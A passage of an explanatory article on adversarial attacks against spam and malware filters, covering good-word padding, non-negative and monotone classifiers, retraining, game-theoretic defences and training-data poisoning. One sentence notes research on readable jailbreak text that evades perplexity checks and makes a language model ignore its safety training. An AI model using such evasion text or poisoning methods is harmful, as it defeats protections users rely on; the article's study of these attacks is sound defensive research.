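| Spam with only "prize" | 3.00, blocked | 3.00, blocked | 3.00, passes |

If the words occur independently, only 2% of spam messages contain both "claim" and "prize", so the filter with a threshold of 3.5 catches only that 2%, compared with 28% for the ordinary filter.

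Choosing different weights would not help. The school note contains every word on the filter's list that the "prize" spam contains, so a spammer can add words to the spam until it has the same listed words as the note. If a filter blocks the spam and passes the note, added words can fool it. A filter that is immune to added words must therefore block every message that contains all the words of a message it blocks. If it blocks a spam message, it must also block an email that forwards that spam to a friend, whatever the sender adds.

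Gimenez and colleagues prove more generally that any detector an attacker can't evade with a given set of changes is equivalent to a monotone classifier on suitably chosen features. The restriction depends on which changes the attacker can make. A filter could still give a negative weight to the sender being in the recipient's address book, because a stranger can't add that to his message.

### The cost on real mail

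*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* measures the trade-off on two public collections, TREC 2006 with about 38,000 emails and TREC 2007 with about 75,000. The filters were logistic regression models based on which of the 10,000 most common words each email contained. The attacker knew all the weights and added the strongest good words to each spam message.

| Collection | Weights | Good words that got all spam through | Accuracy without attack | Spam caught without attack | Share of blocked mail that was spam |
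|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2006 | Ordinary | 7 | 96.5% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| TREC 2006 | Non-negative | No number | 82.6% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| TREC 2007 | Ordinary | 4 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| TREC 2007 | Non-negative | No number | 93.6% | 94.0% | 96.2% |

The ordinary filters were probably easier to beat than they needed to be, because their training penalised the sum of the absolute weights, which discourages evenly spread weights.

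Separating the two kinds of error also makes the loss of accuracy look worse. If the test messages contained the same proportion of spam as the full collections, the non-negative filters wrongly blocked about 15% of legitimate mail in 2006 and about 7% in 2007. Few email providers would accept either rate, and raising the threshold would let even more spam through.

The paper argues that some loss of accuracy is worth accepting because the ordinary filters fail completely under attack. Whether it is depends on how much spam carries enough good words to get past the ordinary filter. The non-negative filter would catch more spam than the ordinary one once that share reached about 17% on the 2006 mail, or about 6% on the 2007 mail. It would still block more legitimate mail, whatever the share.

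The paper also suggests running an ordinary model and a non-negative one side by side and switching to the second when an attack seems to be under way. The paper does not test this setup, which can't avoid the trade-off. If the two models together block the "prize" spam but pass the school note, the spammer can still get through by adding the words that turn the spam into the note.

### Can a monotone classifier lose less?

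The loss of accuracy from non-negative weights varies. In the same paper's malware tests, they reduced MalConv's accuracy from 94.1% to 89.4%, and that of a linear model that looked for short byte sequences from 95.5% to 91.1%. In *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, Kouzemtchenko (2018) had better results with Android apps. His non-negative network missed 6.29% of malware and wrongly flagged 0.75% of harmless apps, which he did not consider a significant loss of accuracy. He also tried penalising negative weights without forbidding them, but the best resulting network did worse on every measure, perhaps because a later layer can multiply a small negative weight by a large positive one.

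By contrast, monotone boosted trees did very badly when restricted to the 40 features that Gimenez and colleagues selected. They measured the chance that a random malicious program scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 50% for a classifier that guesses. This chance was 92.3% for ordinary boosted trees and 76.2% for monotone ones. An ordinary random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 94.6% with the same features and withstood the attacks on 98.5% of programs. It had no guarantee against them, but choosing features whose values are hard to lower gave it most of the protection. A spam filter has less scope for choosing features this way because a spammer can add almost any word.

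If a classifier adds up only non-negative weights, no word can lower the score, but many small weights can give a long legitimate message a high score. In the toy filter, forty words with a weight of 0.1 each would score 4.0, more than "prize" does. Herzog and colleagues designed a monotone classifier, MalSets, that avoids this weakness.

MalSets treats an app as a set of text strings, such as the permissions it requests. A language model converts each string *s* to a list of numbers, and a small neural network turns these into 200 scores, written $\phi_j(s)$. MalSets then keeps only the highest value of each score among all the strings in the app and adds these up with non-negative weights:

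$$\text{score}(S)=b+\sum_j w_j\,\max_{s\in S}\phi_j(s),\qquad w_j\ge 0$$

Adding a string can raise a maximum but can't lower it. Taking the maximum also means that forty weak signals of the same kind count no more than the strongest one. The small network can have negative weights because it processes each string separately, so an added string doesn't change its results for the others.

Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on Android apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, updating them every month with 400 newly labelled apps. None of the five attacks tested got past MalSets, even when the attacker knew the model and could add up to 100 pieces of harmless code. The table lists the F1 scores of several detectors with and without the monotone restriction.

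| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone | Share of F1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 22.8% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37.2% |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 64.9% |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20.2% |

MalSets lost only slightly less, in proportion, than the linear detector. It did much better than the other monotone detectors mainly because its ordinary version was already much better. Replacing the maximum with a sum reduced the F1 score modestly, from 38.4 to 36.3.

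Using more features also helped. The other detectors in the table use a fixed list of 10,000 strings, while MalSets can use any string, including ones that first appeared after training. If a harmless app contains all of the strings in a malicious app that a monotone detector uses, the detector must score the harmless app at least as high. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affects 32% of malware when the detector uses 10,000 strings, 14% when it uses 100,000 and 3% when it uses all strings. A larger vocabulary should help a spam filter in the same way, because fewer legitimate messages will contain every vocabulary word found in a given spam message. But these tests used apps, and a legitimate email that mentions a prize may be harder to separate from spam than a harmless app is from a malicious one.

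### What the attacker can still do

A monotone filter doesn't stop a spammer from removing or misspelling bad words, and it may make this easier. With the threshold at 3.5, one swap gets "claim pr1ze" past the monotone toy filter, but the ordinary filter would still block it. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* argues that forcing spammers to change their message is worthwhile because it takes more effort than adding words. The extra effort may be small, though. In the experiment by Ke and colleagues, people paid to get spam past a filter readily changed a letter or two.

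Herzog and colleagues point out that an attacker can still poison the training data by adding malicious features to harmless samples. In email, this would mean sending legitimate-looking messages that contain spam words, so that the filter learns to give those words less weight.

### Separating the padding from the spam

Another approach keeps the good words but tries to stop them from cancelling out the bad ones. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, divide each message into parts and treat it as spam if at least one part is spam. They use multiple-instance learning, in which training labels apply to groups of items, so the filter learns from messages labelled as spam or legitimate, with no labels for the parts.

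A form of logistic regression gives each part *j* a probability $p_j$ of being spam. The probability that the whole message is legitimate is then the probability that every part is:

$$P(\text{legit})=\prod_j(1-p_j)$$

If one part has a 99% probability of being spam, the message has at most a 1% chance of being legitimate, however innocent the other parts look.

Jorgensen and colleagues tried four ways of dividing a message. One cuts it in half. Another sorts its words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate-like groups, based on how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate training mail. The other two, projection and subtraction, make two versions of the message by comparing it with the average spam and the average legitimate email.

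They tested these methods on 36,674 messages from TREC 2006, which they sorted by date and divided into 11 sets. They trained each filter on one set and tested it on the next, using a vocabulary of 500 words. For the attack, they added random words from a list of 1,000 good words to half of the spam messages. They adjusted the thresholds so that 90% of the messages each filter blocked were spam. The table shows the share of all spam that the filters caught.

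| Filter | No added words | 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Parts by type of word | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Two halves | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Projection | 93.8% | 60.7% |
| Subtraction | 97.4% | 56.5% |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Ordinary SVM | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Ordinary naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |

Since half the spam had no added words, a figure near 50% means nearly all the padded messages got through. Only about 50 of the 500 added words were in the filters' vocabulary, so the rest had no effect.

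Sorting by type of word worked best because the added words all end up in the legitimate-like part and leave the spam-like part unchanged. To check this, Jorgensen and colleagues threw away the neutral and legitimate-like parts. The attack then had no effect, but the filter caught at most 75.7% of spam. Ordinary logistic regression trained only on spam-like words was also immune and caught at most 72.3%. Good words had therefore contributed much of the accuracy on ordinary mail, as in the TREC tests of non-negative weights.

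An attacker who knows more about the filter can remove the benefit it gets from good words. When Jorgensen and colleagues added every good word in the vocabulary to every spam message, the filter that sorted words by type caught 74.3% of spam, about as much as when it used spam-like words alone. Of the messages it blocked, 77.2% were spam. The other multiple-instance filters caught between 35% and 47% of spam, and the ordinary ones less than 6%. The researchers considered all of them defeated for practical purposes, although they thought it unrealistic for a spammer to know the filter so well.

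*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* compares these results with its own non-negative filter, which caught 82.0% of spam on the same collection. The comparison favours non-negative weights, but part of the gap may come from differences in the filters' vocabulary sizes (500 versus 10,000 words) and in how the experiments divided the mail.

### Mixing good words into every part

Cutting a message in half works only if the spammer keeps his padding in one place. Suppose that the toy filter scores the two halves of a message separately and blocks it if either half scores above 0. Adding "meeting attached thanks" to the end of "claim prize" no longer works, because "claim" and "prize" both stay in the first half. But the spammer can put the words where he needs them:

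| Half | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First | claim meeting | −0.69 |
| Second | meeting attached prize | −0.69 |

He still needs only three added words, the same number as against the undivided filter.

Jorgensen and colleagues tried this attack on their own method. They inserted three good words before and after every six words of a spam message until they had added 500. The filter that divided messages in half then caught only 50.6% of spam, compared with 67.3% when the same number of good words came at the end. An attacker can also append so many good words that they fill the second half and extend into the first. This probably explains why that filter's results began to fall sharply only after 50 added words.

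Word position does not affect a filter that sorts words by type. An attacker would instead have to remove or disguise the spam-like words, or find words the filter has sorted wrongly.

### Detecting lists of unrelated words

A filter could also look for the padding itself. A list such as "meeting attached thanks regards agenda" doesn't read like a sentence, and a language model can measure this. Such a model estimates the probability of each word given the words before it. For a text of *n* words, its perplexity is

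$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})\Bigr)$$

If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Ordinary sentences have a lower perplexity than random lists of words because most words in a sentence are fairly predictable. The filter could block messages with high perplexity, or ignore passages with high perplexity when it adds up the weights.

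A few odd words barely change the average for a long message, so the filter has to check short passages separately. Legitimate mail also contains passages that don't read like sentences, such as receipts, lists of names and product codes. Blocking mail that contains them would produce false positives, and ignoring these passages would lose evidence that the mail is legitimate.

The larger problem, as Lowd and Meek expected, is that spammers can put good words in natural sentences instead of lists. "Thanks for the meeting, notes attached" contains all three of the toy filter's good words. Adding it to "claim your prize" lowers the score to −0.47, as the list did. The other words in the sentence have no weight, so the only drawback for the spammer is a slightly longer message.

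Spammers could copy natural padding from real emails long before language models were good at writing it. Jorgensen and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment in which Webb and others combined spam with passages from legitimate emails. Four filters that were up to 98% accurate on ordinary mail were 50% to 75% accurate on these messages. Because the passages were genuine text, a detector of random word lists would have found little, except perhaps an abrupt change of subject where the passage met the spam.

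Attackers have also evaded perplexity checks on language models. Cooper and colleagues cite Zhu and others (2023), who found readable text that passes these checks and makes a model ignore its safety training. A spammer's task is easier, because he only has to include certain words in an otherwise ordinary paragraph. Language models can now write such paragraphs cheaply, with a different one for each message, so a filter can't rely on spotting the same passage twice.

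## Does retraining on attacked messages solve the problem?

A good word stops helping spammers once the filter has learned from enough spam that contains it. Suppose spammers add "meeting" to a fifth of their messages. About 21% of spam then contains the word, compared with 10% of legitimate mail. When the toy filter retrains, the weight of "meeting" rises from −2.30 to +0.73, so adding the word now helps the filter catch spam. Even if spammers add it to only 9% of their messages, its weight rises to about zero.

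Retraining can make the filter block legitimate messages. The school's note about a prize originally got through with a score of −0.69, largely because it mentioned a meeting. With the new weight it scores 2.34, and the filter blocks it.

### A test on Hotmail

Lowd and Meek call frequent retraining the only effective defence they found. To test it, they split their 10,000 Hotmail test messages in half. They padded the spam in one half with words from First-N or Best-N lists, which an attacker builds by sending trial messages to the filter. They then added that half to the 500,000 original training messages, retrained the filters, and attacked the spam in the other half.

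They duplicated the new messages before retraining because 5,000 messages have little effect among 500,000. They tried up to 100 copies and kept the number that gave the best results on the test data, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they should. The table shows the change in the amount of spam blocked, compared with the original filter under no attack.

| Filter and word list | Attack, original filter | Attack, retrained filter | No attack, retrained filter |
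|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, First-N | −62.5% | +0.02% | +0.02% |
| Naive Bayes, Best-N | −87.2% | +1.4% | +1.4% |
| Logistic regression, First-N | −99.8% | +0.3% | +0.6% |
| Logistic regression, Best-N | −99.9% | −0.15% | +0.9% |

Retraining brought both filters back to roughly their original level. Logistic regression had lost almost all of its effectiveness but recovered as well as naive Bayes, so Lowd and Meek suggest that logistic regression depends more on frequent retraining. The table counts only blocked spam, so it doesn't show whether the retrained filters also blocked more legitimate mail.

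A bigger limitation is that the attacker never adapted to the retraining. Lowd and Meek built the word lists by querying the original filters, and they describe no new queries against the retrained ones. Their experiment therefore shows that a filter can unlearn a particular list of 1,000 words, but not that the retrained filter is harder to attack with a newly built list.

A second attack after retraining may not be much harder. In other trials, attacks collected up to 5,000 good words from the same dictionary, so a filter that has unlearned 1,000 of them still has thousands left. After a Best-N attack, the remaining words would be weaker because the first list took the strongest. First-N takes good words as it finds them, so the next list might be about as strong as the first and take a few thousand more queries.

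Spammers can respond to retraining by finding new words. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that a provider can retrain faster than spammers can do this. Li and Vorobeychik are less hopeful, because spammers adapt quickly and retraining requires people to label many new messages.

### Working out what the spammer started with

A designer could try to predict the attack. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats filtering as a game in which each side makes one move. The spammer faces an ordinary naive Bayes filter and changes each message to get it through with the least loss to himself. If that loss would exceed what he gains from delivery, he sends the original. The designer then builds a new filter, assuming the spammer will behave exactly this way.

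The new filter considers every message the spammer might have started with. Let $A(x)$ be the version he sends when his original message is $x$. The probability that a spam message arrives as $x'$ is then

$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

Suppose the toy filter receives the message "claim meeting". If words occur independently, about 7 in 10,000 spam messages naturally contain these two listed words and no others, compared with 15 in 10,000 legitimate ones, so the ordinary filter lets the message through. Another 737 in 10,000 spam messages contain "claim" and no other listed word, and the easiest way to disguise those is to add "meeting". The new filter counts them too, so the comparison becomes 744 to 15, or about 50 to 1 in favor of spam.

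Dalvi and colleagues tested this on Ling-Spam, with 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages. The spammer could make up to 20 word changes per message, or add up to 200 characters in the version that limited added length instead. The table shows the results when blocking a legitimate message is counted as ten times as bad as letting a spam message through.

| Attack | Spam missed, ordinary filter | Spam missed, new filter | Legitimate mail blocked, ordinary filter | Legitimate mail blocked, new filter |
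|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | | 2 | |
| Added words | 481 | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Added words, charged by length | 477 | 94 | 2 | 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 | 2 | 1 |

When spammers added words, the new filter missed almost exactly as much spam as the ordinary filter did without an attack. It can do this because it is given the spammer's costs and the filter he is attacking, which allow it to predict how he will change each message. Dalvi and colleagues admit that neither side is likely to have such information, though they think each could make a rough guess. Lowd and Meek object that the spammer in this game is too clever, because he knows everything about the old filter and finds the best attack, and also too naive, because he doesn't know that the designer has replaced that filter.

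The new filter in the toy example has another problem. A spammer who behaves as predicted never sends "claim" on its own, since the old filter would block it, so the new filter treats a message containing only "claim" as legitimate. Dalvi and colleagues mention that the filter blocks less legitimate mail as a result. But a careless spammer who adds nothing would also get through. Their published results for the new filter cover only altered spam, so they don't measure this.

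### When both sides keep playing

Dalvi and colleagues also ran repeated rounds of attack and defense, which gives some idea of what happens when attackers rebuild their lists. In each round, the spammer trained his own naive Bayes model on the current filter's classifications and used it to choose new words. The designer then updated the filter to account for the new attack.

With added words, the two sides never settled. The filter's performance alternated between two levels because spammers kept dropping and reusing the same words. Once spammers use "meeting" heavily, it stops being a good word and they drop it. In the next round it appears mostly in legitimate mail, so it becomes a good word again and they go back to using it. The filter that anticipated attacks still did much better than plain naive Bayes in every round.

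The models in this experiment were trained only on the latest round, which encourages such cycles. A filter that also trains on older messages would retain more of what it learned from earlier attacks. If spammers add "meeting" to half their messages in every second round, a toy filter trained on both rounds gives the word a weight of +0.95 and doesn't go back to treating it as a sign of real mail. However, the word then also raises the spam score of real mail about meetings, even while spammers are using other words.

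### Retraining until no new attack works

Li and Vorobeychik bring the repeated contest into the training process, so that the filter goes through many rounds before it meets a real spammer. Retraining once on simulated attacks, they argue, doesn't make a filter much more robust. Their method, called RAD, has four steps:

1. Train a filter on the labelled messages.
2. For each spam message, simulate the attacker's best response to this filter.
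3. Add any new altered messages to the training data, labelled as spam, and keep the old ones.
4. Retrain, and repeat until the simulated attacker produces nothing new.

If the number of possible messages is finite, the process must eventually stop. In their experiments it took between 5 and 20 rounds.

When it does stop, the filter comes with a guarantee. Let $\ell(x)$ be the final filter's loss on message $x$, let $x_i^*$ be the attacker's best version of spam message *i* against that filter, and let $N_i$ be all the altered versions of message *i* in the training data. Then

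$$\sum_{\text{legit}}\ell(x_i)+\sum_{\text{spam}}\ell(x_i^*)\;\le\;\sum_{\text{legit}}\ell(x_i)+\sum_{\text{spam}}\Bigl(\ell(x_i)+\sum_{x'\in N_i}\ell(x')\Bigr)$$

The left side is the loss under attack, and the right side is the loss that training minimised. Both sides also include the same penalty on large weights. The inequality holds because the process stopped only when every $x_i^*$ was already in the training data, and no loss is negative. A low training loss therefore implies a low loss under attack, but if the training loss is high, the loss under attack may be high too. The guarantee covers only the training messages and the simulated attacker.

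The simulation is the weak point because finding the best disguise can be computationally hard, and the program often has to settle for a good one. The guarantee doesn't cover a real attacker who finds a better one. Li and Vorobeychik reduce this risk by starting the search from many random points, and report that RAD held up well in several tests where the attacker behaved differently from the simulated one.

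They compare RAD with their exact method, which chooses the weights of a linear filter by solving for the attacker's response. The exact method did significantly better than an ordinary SVM and an SVM that penalised the largest weight. RAD did nearly as well and could handle thousands of features, compared with only dozens for the exact method. RAD also works with any learning algorithm, and didn't seem to reduce accuracy on ordinary mail much.

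Retraining can't solve the problem of the school's note, though, because padded spam can still contain exactly the same listed words as the note. The more words the simulated attacker is allowed to add, the more often such matches will occur.

### Putting probabilities on the attacker

*Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) keeps Dalvi and colleagues' idea of reasoning backwards from an altered message, but drops the assumption that the designer knows what the spammer will do. Instead, it uses adversarial risk analysis, which gives each possible attack a probability.

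The designer first describes what she believes about the spammer's gains, costs and attitude to risk, and about how likely he thinks each message is to be blocked. She expresses these beliefs as ranges or distributions, not as single numbers. A program draws 1,000 imaginary spammers from them, works out the best attack for each, and counts how many would turn message $x$ into $x'$. That share is the probability $p(x\to x')$. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the filter blocks $x'$ when

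$$P(\text{spam})\sum_x p(x\to x')\,P(x\mid\text{spam})\;>\;P(\text{legit})\,P(x'\mid\text{legit})$$

In Dalvi and colleagues' game, every $p(x\to x')$ is 0 or 1. Suppose instead that a spammer whose message contains only "claim" adds "meeting" half the time and otherwise sends the message unchanged. The odds that "claim meeting" is spam fall from about 50:1 to about 25:1, so the filter still blocks it. A message with only "claim" now has odds of 2.8:1 for spam, so the filter no longer lets the unchanged message through.

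Naveiro and colleagues tested the method on Spambase, using 54 words and a spammer who could add one of them to each message. Naive Bayes missed 50% of the altered spam and was 76.1% accurate overall. The new filter missed 17.7%, wrongly blocked 1.9% of legitimate mail and was 91.9% accurate overall. (The paper reports that naive Bayes wrongly blocked 68% of legitimate mail, but only 6.8% fits its overall accuracy.) The results with two added words were as follows:

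| Collection | Accuracy, naive Bayes | Accuracy, new filter | Spam missed, naive Bayes | Spam missed, new filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 72.4% | 90.4% | 60.1% | 18.7% |
| Enron-Spam | 53.4% | 82.4% | 100% | 30.5% |
| Ling-Spam | 80.0% | 95.8% | 100% | 5.7% |

On Enron-Spam, the new filter still blocked 13.2% of legitimate mail, which is far too much for a real provider.

In the main test, the simulated spammer's preferences also exactly matched the averages of the designer's beliefs about them, so her guesses were very good. In a separate test, Naveiro and colleagues varied the spammer's beliefs about the filter. The new method did better than a version that assumed fixed beliefs, and its accuracy stayed above 87%. When the spammer behaved almost as expected, allowing for too much uncertainty made the filter worse.

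The main weakness is the amount of computation, because the filter has to consider every message that might have led to the one it received. Their number grows very fast with the number of added words. For a message with 50 listed words, there are 1,276 possible originals if the spammer added at most two, and more than 13 billion if he added at most ten. In the one-word test, checking a random half of the possible originals roughly halved the typical running time and reduced accuracy only to 90.5%, while checking a tenth reduced it to 84.1%. The experiments covered at most two added words, though, and Lowd and Meek's attackers often needed dozens.

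### How retraining lets an attacker in

An attacker can mistrain a filter that learns from incoming mail. Guillion and Graham-Cumming had already defeated POPFile with a single-word attack. Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes through its training data. Their attacker wants the filter to treat ordinary words as signs of spam, so that it blocks legitimate mail and the victim stops using it. He doesn't care whether his own messages reach anyone.

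In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails that contain an entire dictionary. The victim or the filter correctly labels them as spam, and the retrained filter then treats every word in them as more likely to indicate spam. Nelson and colleagues started with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, and added 101 attack emails, about 1% of the total. When the attack emails contained 90,000 common words from Usenet, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues judge that most users would gain nothing from the filter at that error rate.

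So few messages can do so much damage because most words are rare. SpamBayes scores a word by comparing the share of spam that contains it with the share of legitimate mail that does. Suppose a word occurs in 5 of the 5,000 legitimate messages and in no spam. Its score is 0 before smoothing. After 101 attack emails containing it, the word occurs in 2% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail, and its score rises to 0.95. The score of a common word such as "thanks", which occurred in 5% of spam and 20% of legitimate mail before the attack, only rises from 0.20 to 0.26.

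However, attack emails that make up one percent of the messages make up much more than one percent of the text. When 2% of the messages were attack emails, the Usenet version of the attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. A provider that looked at message length would notice the attack, although an attacker could use a shorter list of well-chosen words.

A focused attack needs far fewer words because it tries to block one particular email. Nelson and colleagues imagine a company that wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid. The company sends the customer spam containing words likely to appear in the bid, such as the competitor's name and products.

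The paper tested this on 20 randomly chosen emails, with a training set of 5,000 messages and 300 attack emails. It gives the attack emails as 16% of the training set, but they are 6%. An attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in an email changed its classification 60% of the time, and a well-informed attacker could keep the email out of the inbox 90% of the time. When the attacker used 100 attack emails and guessed half the words, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

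### Two defences against poisoning

Nelson and colleagues' first defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each new message before the filter learns from it. RONI trains one small filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one, then compares their errors on 50 other messages. It does this five times with different samples and rejects the new message if adding it increases errors too much on average.

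RONI caught every dictionary attack email and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack email caused the small filter to misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while ordinary spam caused at most 4.4 more. But these results come from training sets of only 20 messages, where a single email has a lot of influence, and Nelson and colleagues planned larger tests. RONI might also classify spam padded with many good words as harmful and discard it, which would remove the examples the filter needs to unlearn those words.

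RONI failed against the focused attack. That attack aims to make the filter misclassify one future email, and the 50 messages used for checking may not include any similar email.

The other defence adjusts the two thresholds that separate legitimate, unsure and spam messages. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so a filter might still tell them apart if its thresholds rose too. The defence trains the filter on half the messages, scores the other half, and sets the thresholds from those scores. In the tests, this stopped the filter from labelling any legitimate mail as spam, though a moderate amount was labelled unsure. Almost all spam was also labelled unsure, even when attack emails made up only 1% of the training set, so the user would have had to sort most of the spam by hand.

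### Do spammers actually do this?

People had argued about "Bayesian poisoning" for years before Nelson and colleagues published their attacks in 2008. Graham-Cumming noticed in 2006 that people's opinions matched their commercial interests. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filters, said that poisoning worked. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said it had little effect. Paul Graham also doubted that spammers could guess the right words. Sunbelt Blog's *What is the effect of Bayesian poisoning?* pointed out that Graham-Cumming had an interest too, because he had written POPFile.

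Graham-Cumming's best published evidence on attacks that make a filter block legitimate mail was a 2004 report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd. They added common English words to the spam used for training and testing, and the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. They suggested ignoring common words or treating them as neutral.

Graham-Cumming also tried a new attack, sending a filter spam messages that each contained a single made-up word such as "HLAHEJGE". The filter retrained automatically on its own classifications, so every such message increased its count of spam and reduced the share of spam that contained any real spam word. After 341,700 of these messages, the share of real spam it caught had fallen from 99.8% to just under 97%, which let about 100 real spam messages through. He concluded that poisoning was real,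 "but either impractical or defeatable".

His evidence came from experiments, so it couldn't show how often spammers tried poisoning. Justin Mason, who co-wrote the 2004 report, commented on the paper by Nelson and colleagues when it appeared, in *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list (Mason, 2008). He said their attack was very similar to the one in his own report and that he hadn't seen spammers using it. Spammers had little reason to use it, because a dictionary attack makes a filter useless but earns them money only if the victim then turns the filter off and reads the spam.

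An attacker who can get his messages labelled as legitimate could benefit more directly, by teaching the filter to let his spam through. Nelson and colleagues noted this possibility, but assumed in their own work that the victim would always label attack emails as spam. Email services that learn from user reports may make this attack possible, because the attacker can open accounts and report his own spam as legitimate.

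There is some evidence that attackers try to shift classifiers in their favour. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), a survey of attacks on AI systems, lists poisoning as one of the three main types. The most common form Bursztein reports seeing is "model skewing", in which attackers pollute the training data to move the boundary between what the classifier accepts and rejects. This is stronger evidence of real attempts than the 2006 dispute produced, but it is a general remark from 2018 and doesn't measure how often such attempts succeed against current spam filters.

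Securelist, a site run by the security company Kaspersky, advises designers not to let a small group of users or IP addresses supply most of the training data. This would force attackers to spread their reports over more accounts. But a group could supply less than half the data and still carry out an attack like the one on SpamBayes, which needed only 1% of the training messages.

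## What changes when a model reads words in combination?

Retraining on padded spam changed the weight of "meeting" in every message, which also made the filter worse on legitimate mail about meetings. A model that reads words in combination can make a narrower correction. Suppose the toy filter keeps its five weights and adds a feature worth +2.30 that is present only when "prize" and "meeting" occur in the same message. This is an interaction, meaning that one word's effect on the score depends on which other words are present.

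| Message | Score without the interaction | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| claim prize meeting attached thanks | −0.47 | 1.83 |
| thanks, meeting attached | −5.08 | −5.08 |
| School note (prize, meeting, thanks) | −0.69 | 1.61 |
| claim meeting | −0.69 | −0.69 |

"Meeting" now has no net effect when it appears with "prize", so the filter blocks the padded spam. A colleague's note about a meeting scores the same as before. The school's note contains both words, so "meeting" no longer counts in its favor.

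Let $w_k$ be the weight of word *k* and $w_{kj}$ the weight of its pair with word *j*. Adding *k* to a message *x* then changes the score by

$$w_k+\sum_{j\text{ in }x}w_{kj}$$

The spammer needs words for which this sum is negative, and he can still find them. If the filter also has the good word "agenda", with a weight of −2.00 and no learned pair with "claim" or "prize", then "claim prize attached thanks agenda" scores −0.17 and gets through with three added words, the same number as before. He can also misspell "prize", which removes its weight and all its interactions.

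### Most pairs are too rare to learn

A vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 possible pairs. If two words each occur independently in one message in a thousand, both occur in one message in a million. A training set of 500,000 messages, the size Lowd and Meek used, would contain an average of 0.5 messages with both words.

Storing so many features is the easier problem. A program can convert each pair to a number that assigns it to one of a fixed set of slots, with some pairs sharing a slot. *Hashing Representations for Machine Learning* describes this method and names the CRM114 spam filter as the closest earlier work. But if a pair never occurred in the training mail, its slot holds no information about it.

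Before spammers start padding, few messages of any kind mention both a prize and a meeting, so training is unlikely to give the pair a positive weight. The filter learns the interaction from padded spam that has already arrived, and the spammer can then switch to a good word he hasn't yet used with the same sales pitch.

### From pairs to phrases

Designers can cut the number of combinations by counting only words that occur close together. The simplest version adds a feature for each pair of neighbouring words. CRM114 instead moves a window of five words along the text and combines the first word with every subset of the other four, which gives 2⁴ = 16 features per position. For "claim your free prize today", these include "claim" alone, "claim your", "claim [gap] free", "claim [gap] [gap] prize" and the whole phrase. Gaps are part of the feature, so "claim prize" and "claim [gap] prize"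 are different features.

Siefkes, Assis and colleagues, in *Combining Winnow and Orthogonal Sparse Bigrams for Incremental Spam Filtering*, keep only the four pairs from each window and leave out the single words. They tested this on 4,147 emails in ten random orders, counting errors on the last 500 messages of each. Over these 5,000 classifications, a linear classifier made 23 errors with single words, 24 with neighbouring pairs and 16 with pairs from a window of five. The differences are small, and nobody was attacking the filter, although some of the spam may already have contained padding. The emails contained about 55,000 distinct words and other strings, which could form some three billion ordered pairs, but only about 220,000 neighbouring pairs occurred.

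Other filters of this kind have done well on ordinary mail. Hovold reports that word sequences can improve naive Bayes. *OSBF-Lua* (Assis, 2007) describes a filter built on sparse word pairs that was among the top performers in the TREC 2006 evaluation.

Yerazunis (2004), in *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy*, compared several versions of CRM114's approach on the same emails. Single words gave 92 errors in 5,000 classifications, and the 16 features per window gave 69. Giving longer phrases much more weight reduced the errors to 56. Word order seemed to contribute little, since combinations that ignored order gave 71 errors and ordered sequences gave 78.

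Yerazunis suggests that the heavier weights help because they let the filter learn rules such as "either of these words, but not both", which no sum of single-word weights can express. He calls this explanation likely but unproven. I don't think such a rule needs the heavier weights, because a plain sum can express it once the pair is a feature with its own weight.

With weights of −1 for "viagra", −1 for "pharmacy" and an additional +3 when both appear, a message with only one of these words scores −1 and a message with both scores +1.

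The heavier weights do matter for an attacker. Suppose that a phrase has occurred *s* times in spam and *h* times in legitimate mail. Yerazunis's filter gives it a spam probability of

$$\frac12+\frac{(s-h)\,W}{C_1\,(s+h+C_2)\cdot 256}$$

where *W* is 1 for a single word, 4 for two words, then 16, 64 and 256 for five. With his example constants, $C_1=2$ and $C_2=1$, a single word that has occurred ten times in legitimate mail and never in spam has a weight of −0.007. A five-word phrase with the same record has a weight of −3.04, more than 400 times as much. A list of loose good words therefore hardly moves the score, but a copied sentence can move it a long way.

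### Why spammers paste whole passages

Text added at the end of a message leaves every original phrase intact and adds new ones, a few of which combine words from both texts. With CRM114's window, a 100-word passage adds 1,600 features, of which only 49 include a word from the original message. Yerazunis, Chhabra and colleagues (2005) point out in *A Unified Model of Spam Filtration* that in a filter that adds up its evidence, the score of the joined text is the sum of the scores of its parts. Apart from the effect of those 49 features, a passage that scores −20 on its own therefore lowers the score of any spam by 20.

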